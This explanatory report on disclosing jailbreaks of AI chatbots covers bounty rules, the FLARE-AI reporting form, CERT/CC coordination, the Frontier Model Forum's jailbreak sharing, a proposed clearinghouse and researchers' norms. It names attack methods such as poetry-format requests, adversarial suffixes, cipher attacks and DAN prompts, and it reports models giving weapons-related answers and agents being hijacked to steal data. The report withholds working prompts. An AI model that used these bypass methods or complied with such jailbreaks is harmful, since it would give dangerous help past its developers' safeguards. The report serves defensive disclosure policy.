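Anthropic also published a detailed list of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers should block, so a finder can judge whether a result is worth reporting. The classifiers should block all help with malware, ransomware or the sabotage of power and water systems. They should also block exploit development and the discovery of flaws that other widely available models would miss, although security professionals need both for legitimate work. Finding flaws that other tools can already find falls largely within the safety margin, so a finder who gets only that far probably has a minor jailbreak at most. Getting Claude to reveal its system prompt, as Pliny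 said he had done, does not count, because Anthropic publishes those prompts.

Anthropic said it was creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple a banking system, it promised to start deploying temporary protections as soon as it confirmed their severity. If it keeps that promise, someone with an urgent report has much less reason to go to the government or to X.

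It is hard to tell whether the programme works, because as of early December 2026 Anthropic does not appear to have published how many reports it has received, how it scored them or how quickly it fixed the problems. Finders may publish by agreement, so they could supply some of this information. If they included the dates of the report and the fix, outsiders would have their first independent measure of how fast Anthropic responds.

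## FLARE-AI and the proposed jailbreak clearinghouse

Anthropic lets people who report a cyber jailbreak in Fable 5 tell other affected developers too, but they have to identify and contact each developer themselves. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms. Many finders tell only one company, which has little commercial reason to help its competitors, so a jailbreak that transfers to other companies' models can keep working on them.

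### From a broader definition to a central office

The standard catalogue of software vulnerabilities covers weaknesses that harm a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent fits this definition badly, because it has not leaked any data and still runs normally. Cattell and colleagues addressed this problem in their 2024 proposal, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, by suggesting the wider term "flaw", meaning any unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and scope.

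Under the scheme, developers would publish an extended model card, a document describing what a model is for and where its limits lie. An automated system would try to reproduce each report, and an independent panel would settle disputes. Without a panel, a company could dismiss a valid report by saying the model's error rate was normal, using figures that no outsider can check. Some mistakes are expected and not worth reporting, such as a spam filter missing one email. A jailbreak is much more like an easy way to get any email past the filter, which is worth reporting.

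Defining a flaw as "unexpected" behaviour leaves a loophole. Some companies already exclude AI flaws from their policies as expected behaviour, and OpenAI says it expects universal jailbreaks to exist for any model. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by defining a flaw as anything that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit safety or security policy, whether or not the developer expected it.

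Hundreds of people tried Coordinated Flaw Disclosure at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2024. They received model cards, filed reports with statistical evidence, and could take disputes to a panel. Longpre and colleagues consider this proof that the process can work at scale, though it is weaker evidence that it would work with companies that never agreed to take part.

In March 2025 more than 30 researchers called for a better way to report AI flaws. In MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*, their lead author, Shayne Longpre, called the existing situation "a little bit of the Wild West". Some people posted jailbreaks on X, others told only one of the affected companies, and others kept quiet because they feared a ban or prosecution. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarised the group's proposals,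 including a standard report form, legal wording to protect good-faith research, and a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass reports to everyone affected.

### One report through FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI, released on 1 July 2026, is an open-source website built around such a form. Its designers first compared 12 existing reporting systems run by AI developers, security bodies and public databases. Three allowed anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations. OpenAI's security form had seven fields, while one run by MITRE had 53. Only two forms asked whether the finder had already gone public or was about to, although the people who handle reports said they needed this to judge urgency.

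Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports of a weakness with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have it too.

Between June and August 2025 the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The experts included staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but nobody from xAI, which sent Rich Barton-Cooper only an automated reply that October. Finders wanted a short form, but recipients wanted detail. Some security researchers tested prototypes by reporting real flaws they had found.

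Suppose someone finds a jailbreak that works on two companies' chatbots. The form opens with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

For most jailbreaks the finder would answer no, yes and no. Answering yes to the question about bad intentions brings up further questions about misuse. Answering yes to the last question ends the ordinary submission and directs the finder to the proper authorities, because possessing the evidence may itself be a crime.

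The finder then must complete six fields and can fill in up to 30. Developers told the team that they need to know the model's version and whether the finder reached it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most existing forms collect only the model's name. FLARE-AI also lists policies that the flaw may violate and suggests who should receive the report. It then generates a file in a standard format that the recipients' software can read. The finder can just download the file or choose where to send it.

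Most of FLARE-AI's delivery system was unfinished at launch. Longpre and colleagues describe sending a report to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases, but the public version was a demonstration that delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to accept them. Finders had to send the file to any other recipient by hand.

The best-documented connection since then is to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to handle software flaws. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, experts from CERT/CC and the university's AI security response team review a report submitted there and, if they think it warrants action, contact the affected developers and the companies that build products on their models. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the response team and advised FLARE-AI, points out that someone who finds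 a problem in one model is not checking every other vendor's models for it.

As of early December 2026, the FLARE-AI team does not appear to have announced direct delivery of reports to any of the largest AI developers, or said how many reports people have filed. It has a working form and a useful link to CERT/CC, but it has no results yet showing that either gets jailbreaks fixed sooner.

Someone who wants the US government to act may need to report separately to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. According to a notice on CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, CISA is moving to its own platform and will accept reports only there after 17 November 2026.

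### CERT/CC's jailbreak cases in 2025

CERT/CC had handled jailbreaks before FLARE-AI existed. According to SC Media, Dave Kuszmar turned to CERT/CC after failing to reach OpenAI about a ChatGPT jailbreak. CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024 and reproduced the jailbreak. It published *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) on 30 January, 45 days after the notification. By then OpenAI had added a mitigation, and a spokesperson thanked Kuszmar for disclosing the problem.

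That case involved one company, but in March 2025 CERT/CC began notifying several about two jailbreaks that worked on competing chatbots with almost the same wording. One of the two also came from Kuszmar. CERT/CC told OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. When it published on 25 April, the first five companies had had 50 days, but X had had only 17. CERT/CC also listed Microsoft's Copilot as affected but didn't say when it told Microsoft.

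CERT/CC reported that various vendors had sent statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks, but readers could not tell which vendors had blocked which ones. It published only DeepSeek's statement, in which the company promised to keep improving its safeguards but considered the finding a traditional jailbreak, not a flaw in the system's architecture.

CERT/CC warned at least seven companies, far more than most finders could reach alone, and the companies could not postpone publication indefinitely. But its note shows very little about what they did with the warning. CERT/CC also considered both jailbreaks low severity on their own. Nobody has shown that the same process would be safe for a universal jailbreak that gives detailed help with biological weapons.

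### What developers share with each other

The largest developers can also warn one another through the Frontier Model Forum's voluntary sharing agreement of March 2025 (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). The Forum had earlier arranged briefings for researchers at other member companies about jailbreaks that Anthropic published.

The Frontier Model Forum's members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from early 2026, reports that they had exchanged whole repositories of jailbreaks. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), also from the Forum, states that recipients may use the material only for specified safety purposes, such as improving safeguards or testing models. The Forum also built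 legal and technical protections for trade secrets and made sure the exchange complied with competition law, which would be hard for rivals to do case by case.

Sharing through the Forum is probably the fastest way to get a dangerous prompt to another large developer's safeguards team, but it doesn't reach every developer. Five of the eight companies whose chatbots CERT/CC listed in April 2025 are members. DeepSeek, Mistral and the company behind Grok are not. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-member developers, but it had not named any by May 2026.

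Outsiders also cannot see how well the exchange works. The Forum reports that the exchange has led to concrete improvements in safety and security, but does not say how many jailbreaks members have shared or how quickly they blocked them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to publish how much they use the exchange.

### An independent clearinghouse

In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed an independent organisation that would deal with both finders and developers. It would accept reports year-round, after checking each finder's identity. Its staff would grade every jailbreak on a common scale, with help from outside specialists who could judge whether the model's answers were dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum's rating system, which Ferreira describes, could be a starting point.

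The clearinghouse would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and set an embargo long enough for a reasonable attempt at a fix. Developers could exchange defences through it, including data for training classifiers. When the embargo ended, the finder would receive a bounty and could publish with credit. The clearinghouse would also publish statistics on how many jailbreaks it received for each model, how serious they were and how long the developer took to fix them.

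The statistics could be the most valuable part. Customers and governments now depend mainly on what developers choose to tell them, plus occasional outside tests. An organisation that received reports about every company could show, for example, that one company usually blocks a jailbreak within a week while another takes three months. Raw counts could mislead, though, because a popular model with a generous bounty would attract more reports than an obscure one with weaker safeguards.

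FLARE-AI supplies part of this plan by preparing reports and sending them on, but it has no staff of its own to check the answers, negotiate an embargo or pay anyone. CERT/CC can coordinate, so the plan mainly lacks consistent grading, money for finders and a safe way to handle the most dangerous reports.

### Who pays

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that participating developers fund the bounties. Sharing the cost makes sense when a jailbreak works on several developers' models. If five companies split a $50,000 reward, the most OpenAI currently offers for a biological jailbreak, each would pay $10,000 to learn about a weakness in its own model.

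Companies outside the scheme would benefit too if the clearinghouse warned everyone for free, so a company could save money by not joining. Warning only paying companies, however, would leave the public exposed to everyone else's unfixed models. A workable compromise might be to warn every affected developer and reserve extras, such as the shared training data, for those that contribute.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't say who would pay for the staff. Developers could, but they would then be paying the people who grade them. A fixed annual fee would be safer than a charge for each serious report, which would give companies a financial reason to dispute every grade. Public money is another possibility. CISA, for example, sponsors CERT/CC's vulnerability work.

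When a jailbreak affects several models, Mozilla's bounty programme 0DIN publishes a short summary and sells the full prompts, their variants and detection signatures to customers. This raises money from defenders who need the information. But it also gives 0DIN a reason to add customers, which is a bad incentive when a jailbreak helps with biological weapons, because each new customer is another place the prompt could leak from.

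### Who may see a dangerous report

A developer's safeguards team needs the prompt, and whoever grades the report needs at least some of the model's answers. Very few other people need either. Government officials could usually decide whether to get involved using only a description of what the jailbreak unlocks, how reliably it works and which models it affects.

Distributing jailbreak reports as widely as FLARE-AI does could be risky. Once a finder names a model, the system automatically suggests developers, coordinators and incident databases as recipients, and some of those databases exist to publish what they receive. Their editors might well withhold a jailbreak that still works, but a finder in a hurry should not have to rely on that. The form diverts reports of child sexual abuse material at the start, and it could reasonably do the same for detailed weapons instructions, leaving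 public databases off the list of suggested recipients until the developers have a fix.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the clearinghouse to check finders' identities because it would be dealing with people who have dangerous material. But refusing a report from someone who won't give a name doesn't take the jailbreak away from them, and Pliny the Liberator, for example, might never sign up under his legal name. FLARE-AI requires no identification, and CERT/CC accepts pseudonyms. A clearinghouse could likewise accept reports without checking identities, and require identity checks only before paying a bounty or showing a finder other people's submissions.

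**Telling governments about jailbreaks may discourage developers from sharing information.** The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if sharing triggers reporting duties, regulatory penalties or lawsuits. The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June gave the Forum's members another reason for concern. But officials who first learn of a jailbreak from the press may react even more abruptly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's plan would be easier to accept if companies and officials agreed in advance which grades of jailbreak to report to the government immediately and what the government could demand in response.

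### When a developer does nothing

A clearinghouse would have no legal power to make a company fix a jailbreak. CERT/CC can't force vendors to fix software flaws either, so it relies on its publication deadline. CERT/CC's *General Policy Questions* lists factors it considers when deciding whether to take a case, including whether the vendor has failed to respond, typically for about two weeks, and whether several vendors are affected.

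For an unfixed universal jailbreak, the clearinghouse could withhold the technique but publish the jailbreak's grade, the date it notified the developer, and whether the jailbreak still worked when staff retested it. None of this requires the developer's cooperation, though testers might need protection from account bans. This would improve on CERT/CC's 2025 note, which left the status of nearly every company's fix unknown.

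Public embarrassment puts the most pressure on companies that market themselves as safe. Companies with the worst records would have the least reason to join, and might fear that published figures on slow fixes would help someone sue them. The clearinghouse should therefore cover every widely used model, whether or not its developer has joined. Even then, a company that doesn't mind bad publicity could ignore the clearinghouse, and only a regulator could set deadlines backed by penalties. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that their system could be a basis for such deadlines.

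A government clearinghouse would not necessarily have the power to order companies to fix flaws. In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, which collects and prioritises reports of software flaws. It coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Experts quoted in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government's promises for Gold Eagle were overblown, but that it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

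### A target for thieves

A database of working jailbreaks for every leading model would be very attractive to criminals and foreign intelligence services. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that collecting flaws in one place creates a target, so they designed FLARE-AI not to store reports centrally. That protects the website, but every organisation that receives a report still has a copy.

Suppose, for illustration, that each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking its reports in a given year, independently of the others. A report held by one organisation then has a 1% chance of leaking, while a report sent to 12 has about an 11% chance (1 − 0.99¹²). Keeping all reports in one place therefore makes any particular jailbreak less likely to leak, but a leak would be much worse because a thief could take the whole collection at once.

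For the most dangerous reports, keeping fewer copies is probably worthwhile if the central organisation protects them properly. It could keep prompts and harmful answers in separate systems, send each prompt only to developers whose models it affects, and delete answers once the graders have finished with them. It could not delete every prompt after a fix, because developers may need old prompts to train later classifiers and the same prompt may work again on a new model.

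Hosting shared training data, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest, would make the clearinghouse's collection larger and more useful to a thief. But such collections would exist even without a clearinghouse. The Frontier Model Forum's members have already exchanged repositories of jailbreaks, and 0DIN sells access to its own. The public knows very little about how well the current owners protect these collections.

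## The informal rules of 2025 and how the cases compare

Until someone sets up a clearinghouse, people who find jailbreaks mostly follow habits learned from one another. Piao and colleagues found that companies' disclosure policies began to cover AI flaws only after academics had studied such flaws and real incidents had occurred. By the end of 2025, practitioners broadly agreed on posting harmless demonstrations and keeping detailed weapons instructions out of public view. Many warned developers before publishing a strong technique, but many did not, and practitioners disagreed on whether to release working prompts.

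### Open sharing in the first months

The best evidence of how these habits began is *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, for which Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, as the first ChatGPT jailbreaks were spreading. They started with the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each to suggest others. The interviewees included Simon Willison, staff at Microsoft and Google, several academics, an artist and someone who did the inventory at a cannabis farm.

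Most of them attacked models in their spare time, out of curiosity or for fun. Many also worried about what would happen if nobody tested the models in public. One wanted people to see that OpenAI's chief executive did not have the technology under control. Others hoped for a job in the field or enjoyed the attention, including one whose post about ChatGPT rewriting a pop song in the style of the *Canterbury Tales* reached about 100,000 people.

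Jailbreakers shared their results on Twitter, Reddit, Discord and Slack, and were careful to credit each other's ideas. Professionals used these posts too. One said their team had begun with an academic framework but ended up doing "what literally every Twitter user has been doing". Professional red teamers from different companies were already sharing some things privately in an invitation-only Slack group.

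Only one participant had received criticism for publicising jailbreaks, and only once. Inie and colleagues used "responsible disclosure" as one of 265 labels to sort the interviews but did not discuss it in their findings. That suggests warning developers was not yet a major concern, although the interviewers asked mainly about motives and methods.

The study is good evidence that the most visible jailbreakers shared openly at the start. It cannot show how many others kept quiet, because the researchers looked for people who posted in public. It also predates the models that made developers worry about CBRN weapons.

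*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), a later study based on 22 interviews, describes a more guarded profession. It notes that companies often do red teaming under confidentiality and that academics typically keep their work private until publication. The researchers say this to explain why they chose interviews, not as a finding.

The informal rules probably don't reach most people who jailbreak chatbots. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), a survey of ordinary users, found 168 men and 60 women who had tried jailbreaking one. Many wanted to test the chatbot's limits, to amuse themselves or to get information it had refused to give. People with those motives have little reason to learn how security researchers report flaws.

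### Harmless demonstrations and dangerous answers

One of Inie's participants explained why few people objected to posting a chatbot's rude answer. The participant said "who cares" if only the user sees it, but thought it mattered if someone tricked a social media bot into insulting other people. Google later used similar reasoning to exclude jailbreaks that affect only a user's own session. The early jailbreakers applied the idea loosely, though, as the games they described included getting a model to give a recipe for methamphetamine or ideas for crimes.

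By 2025, researchers who published their work usually left out the dangerous parts of a model's answers. Rich Barton-Cooper redacted his evidence about a chemical weapon even in a private email to xAI. Pliny the Liberator was less careful in June 2026, when he posted screenshots of what he said were Claude Fable 5's answers about chemistry and explosives. Anthropic, however, said the screenshots contained only general public information.

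Agreement was broadest on CBRN weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic require secrecy in their bounties, and researchers outside those programmes also withheld working prompts and detailed answers. But many of these researchers did not think they had to hide that a safeguard had failed, and this is the main dispute over the bounties' non-disclosure agreements. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that many jailbreakers publish on X instead of accepting indefinite silence. They do not say how many do so or how many of the posts concern CBRN weapons, so it is hard to tell how often people break this rule.

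### Withholding the prompt but publishing the result

In 2025 a researcher announced on a public forum that a jailbreak worked on some of the latest models from Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The researcher sent the technical details privately to all three companies and left the prompts out of the post.

The test used six dangerous requests, on subjects from biological weapons to defrauding elderly people. The researcher sent each request to every model ten times and had a language model score the answers from 0 (harmless) to 4 (very harmful). Gemini 2.5 Pro and most of the Claude 4 models gave the most harmful answers. OpenAI's models and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash were the least affected. Claude Opus 4 returned nothing to the requests about anthrax, probably because Anthropic's classifiers had blocked them.

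Readers learned which models were weakest and that one safeguard seemed to work, without getting anything they could paste into a chatbot, but they had to take the results on trust. The researcher admitted that the scoring model probably rated some answers as more harmful than they were, and did not say how much notice the companies had received or whether they had fixed anything.

Researchers disclosed more in a November 2025 study. They announced that writing requests as poems could get past many models' safeguards, and that this worked 62% of the time overall. According to Engadget's *AI chatbots can be tricked with poetry to ignore their safety guardrails*, they kept the poems themselves secret as "too dangerous to share with the public". But they thought making similar ones was "probably easier than one might think", as TechPlugged's *Study shows poetic prompts can jailbreak major AI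 chatbots* reports. If they were right, keeping the poems secret protected very little, because anyone who had read a headline about the study knew what to try.

A finder can therefore safely describe more of a technique when it takes more skill to turn the description into a working prompt. By keeping the whole technique private, the forum researcher gave attackers less help than the poetry team did, but also gave other developers less warning.

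Many people rejected this compromise and published everything. Pliny posts complete prompts, and Shen and colleagues released their whole collection of jailbreaks. In a neighbouring field, *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviewed 54 papers on using language models as autonomous hackers and found that researchers had released their code or prompts for 27 of them. Those who withheld this material took no other concrete precaution. Researchers released material for 40% of the peer-reviewed papers, compared with 68% of those that had appeared only as preprints.

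Some security researchers see withholding as a failure. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, surveyed 80 peer-reviewed papers on attacking and defending language models and found that 36% came without usable code. They argue that attackers will always make time to rebuild an attack from its description, but defenders are too busy to do so. They advise releasing code when appropriate, and otherwise asking whether the attack should be public at all. That question applies well to the poetry study, whose published description gave others enough to start from.

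### Warning the developer first

None of the 80 papers said the researchers had warned a developer before publishing. About half did not discuss ethics. Lent and colleagues conclude that the field has no culture of coordinated disclosure.

The survey may make jailbreakers look worse than they are. Its authors searched for terms such as "adversarial" and "backdoor", not "jailbreak", and many of the papers covered attacks on old or home-made models with no obvious company to warn. Some researchers may also have sent a warning without mentioning it. The survey also left out preprints, so it did not count the 2023 adversarial-suffix paper, whose authors did warn companies, though only a few days before publication.

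Clearer examples of people notifying companies come from outside the survey. Nicholas Carlini and his colleagues told OpenAI about a way to steal part of a model, and published in 2024 only after the company had reduced the risk. The poetry researchers contacted every company involved, although eWeek's *AI’s Safety Barriers Undermined by Poetic Jailbreaks* reports that only Anthropic had replied. Michael Bargury, who argues against reporting every prompt, still reported his attacks before demonstrating them in August 2025.

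A common reason for not warning anyone, which *ADVERSA* gives, is that the technique is already known. This is reasonable if developers have already had a chance to block it. But a developer may not know that an old technique still works on its newest model, and sending an email takes little effort.

Lent and colleagues recommend 60 to 90 days' notice. That is longer than a developer needs to retrain a classifier, but it is little burden for academics, who can notify the developer when they submit a paper and wait during peer review. It would be much harder on someone like Pliny, who wants to publish on the day a model comes out.

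### The British guidance of September 2025

In September 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute (AISI) published advice on what they called safeguard bypasses, written by Kate S of the cyber centre and Robert Kirk of AISI. AISI's *From bugs to bypasses* presents the advice as a study of how far methods from cybersecurity can help. According to Rowe in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, Kate S and Kirk drew partly on AISI's work as a judge in a competition, run by the security company Gray Swan, to attack AI agents.

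They welcomed the new bounties from OpenAI and Anthropic, and expected such programmes to encourage responsible disclosure. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists their main recommendations. Developers should clearly define what counts as a success, and should look for weaknesses and deal with them before inviting outsiders. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for example with a unique identifier for each. Developers also need sound security practices first, or they may mishandle the reports.

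Despite the magazine's headline, the agencies endorsed programmes that let the public report bypasses, not publishing them. They also warned that sorting reports could take a lot of work and that a programme does not in itself make a model safer.

Kate S and Kirk left several questions open:

- What else could developers borrow from cybersecurity?
- What incentives do participants need?
- How should developers mitigate the weaknesses that people find?
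- How could organisations work together on attacks that transfer between models?
- How should they judge severity, especially without knowing how someone will use the model?
- How public should the programmes be?

Two of these questions had partial answers by mid-2026. Anthropic and its partners drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, and FLARE-AI offered a way to send one report to several developers. The last question remained unsettled even within one company, since Anthropic lets finders publish cyber jailbreaks at an agreed time but forbids them to reveal CBRN jailbreaks without its consent.

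The advice was written for developers, so it gave finders little help in deciding when to publish. In practice, AISI's own testers report weaknesses to OpenAI and Anthropic, which work on fixes and then publish the broader lessons. Most finders could not copy this arrangement, because the companies give AISI non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

### Harmless stand-in targets

Proving that a safeguard fails usually requires making the model produce something its developer tried hard to prevent, which may be illegal, offensive or dangerous. *Legitimising AI Red-Teaming by Public*, a post on a discussion forum, proposes avoiding this by having a company announce that its model will never do some harmless thing, such as write stories about Victorian England, and try as hard to prevent that as to prevent real harm. Anyone who got the model to write such a story could post it as proof.

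The stand-in target has to be about as hard to defend as the dangerous ones. If a company could keep its promise by filtering out a few words, the result would be little evidence of how well its other safeguards work. Success against the stand-in should also correlate with success against the dangerous targets.

The same post suggests letting people keep their methods secret, so that a company cannot block each reported example and claim to have solved the problem. An independent organisation could run the tests and publish the results. This would measure safeguards well but do little to help fix them, because the developer would learn that its model had failed without learning how.

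One commenter objected that stand-ins would distract companies from real threats. Another thought them unnecessary, since a tester could ask for drug- or bomb-making instructions that are already easy to find online. The post's author replied that a company can dismiss such a result because the information is so easy to find. OpenAI and Google do exclude some answers that anyone could find with a search engine.

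In almost every round of HackAPrompt, a competition in attacking AI models, contestants had to make a model print the same harmless phrase. The competition shows that harmless targets can work on a large scale. But Inie and colleagues wondered whether this goal had influenced contestants' strategies, and a trick that makes a model print one fixed phrase may well be useless for getting a detailed answer about chemistry.

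Classifiers might make better stand-ins possible. Anthropic trains its classifiers on a written list of forbidden content, so it could add a harmless subject to the list in a test version. A tester could then show that a technique beats the classifier by getting the model to discuss that subject. A science quiz could show whether the jailbroken model still gives competent answers, and Anthropic already uses one to measure how much jailbreaks degrade Claude. Neither test would require producing weapons instructions.

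### The eight cases side by side

The cases below differ in kind. Bargury's is an argument supported by his own demonstrations, and FLARE-AI is a reporting tool. None involves a finder who told nobody, because such cases rarely become known.

| Case | Who heard first | What became public | Harm at stake | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Do Anything Now" prompts, from December 2022 | Reddit users | Complete prompts | Mostly offensive text at first, later help with crime | Little for months; a model version of November 2023 resisted most of them |
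| Adversarial suffixes, July 2023 | Four companies, a few days early at most | The paper, the code and some examples | Any forbidden answer, though models were weaker then | Companies blocked known strings; researchers built defences and shared tests |
| Anthropic's challenge, February 2025 | Anthropic; Pliny posted an interface bug on X | Results and types of technique, without the prompts | Chemical weapons | $55,000 in prizes; better classifiers in January 2026 |
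| Bargury's essay, April 2025, and later attacks | His readers for the essay; vendors for the attacks | His argument, then demonstrations | Hijacked agents and stolen data | Vendors blocked some attacks; older ones still worked |
| Barton-Cooper's report to xAI, October 2025 | xAI | Nothing until August 2026, then an account without the prompt | Chemical weapons | An automated reply; no known fix |
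| OpenAI's biology bounties, from July 2025 | OpenAI | Rules and rewards, but no results | Biological and chemical weapons | A doubled reward; other effects unknown |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Pliny's followers; separately, Anthropic and the US government | Pliny's screenshots; press accounts of Amazon's technique | Mainly hacking | 19 days offline, a new classifier and a draft severity scale |
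| FLARE-AI, July 2026 | Recipients the finder chooses | The reporting tool | Any AI flaw | A link to CERT/CC; no evidence yet of faster fixes |

### Why people chose differently

**Severity** explains much of the secrecy. The people who posted DAN prompts mostly wanted jokes and offensive opinions, while the challenge, the xAI report and OpenAI's bounties all concerned weapons, and none of the working prompts from those cases became public. But it does not explain how companies and governments reacted. xAI sent an automated reply to a report about a chemical weapon, whereas a finding that Anthropic considered minor led to two models being taken offline. That finding came from Amazon, whose chief executive could speak directly to a cabinet secretary.

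**Fixability** matters because a finder who expects no fix has less reason to wait for one. Bargury and the suffix researchers both used this argument for publishing. Lent and colleagues add that users need to know about flaws developers cannot patch so they can decide whether to accept the risk. Their example is LAION-5B, a set of training images found to contain child sexual abuse material. Companies that had trained models on it could not remove the problem with a few lines of code, but disclosure let them choose between retraining their models and accepting the risk.

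The argument is much weaker for a weapons jailbreak because the victims cannot protect themselves. It has weakened further as developers have learned to block individual techniques within weeks.

**The number of affected developers** can be a reason to publish sooner or to wait. Lent and colleagues point out that researchers can automate a test on dozens of models but still have to write to each company personally. This takes time, so a finder may be tempted to warn a few companies and then publish, as the suffix researchers did. But if some developers have not heard about a technique, or will never fix it, publishing the prompt leaves their models exposed. For a severe jailbreak, this is a good reason to withhold the prompt for longer and to use a coordinator.

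**Trust in the channel** explains differences that the other three cannot. Everyone in Anthropic's challenge faced the same questions, safeguards and company. Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova submitted their jailbreak and took the prize, but Pliny refused to compete because Anthropic would not release the data.

Finders have some grounds for distrust. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) reports that developers have targeted some AI researchers over their work, and that some researchers have been told to redact their findings. In its summer 2026 ratings, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite, the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, partly because they took little input from outsiders. Meta got a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-.

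A finder may also lose patience with a well-meaning company because its official address doesn't work. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* is an example. Its researchers wrote to Anthropic's user-safety address in April and May 2026 but got no meaningful response. They then emailed individual safety researchers at addresses they had found on Anthropic's papers. One answered and promised to pass their detailed report to the right teams.

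Dave Kuszmar had similar trouble before CERT/CC took up his ChatGPT jailbreak. OpenAI and several US authorities did not listen to him, according to heise online's article *ChatGPT*. In both cases the finder made progress only after reaching someone who knew where to send the report.
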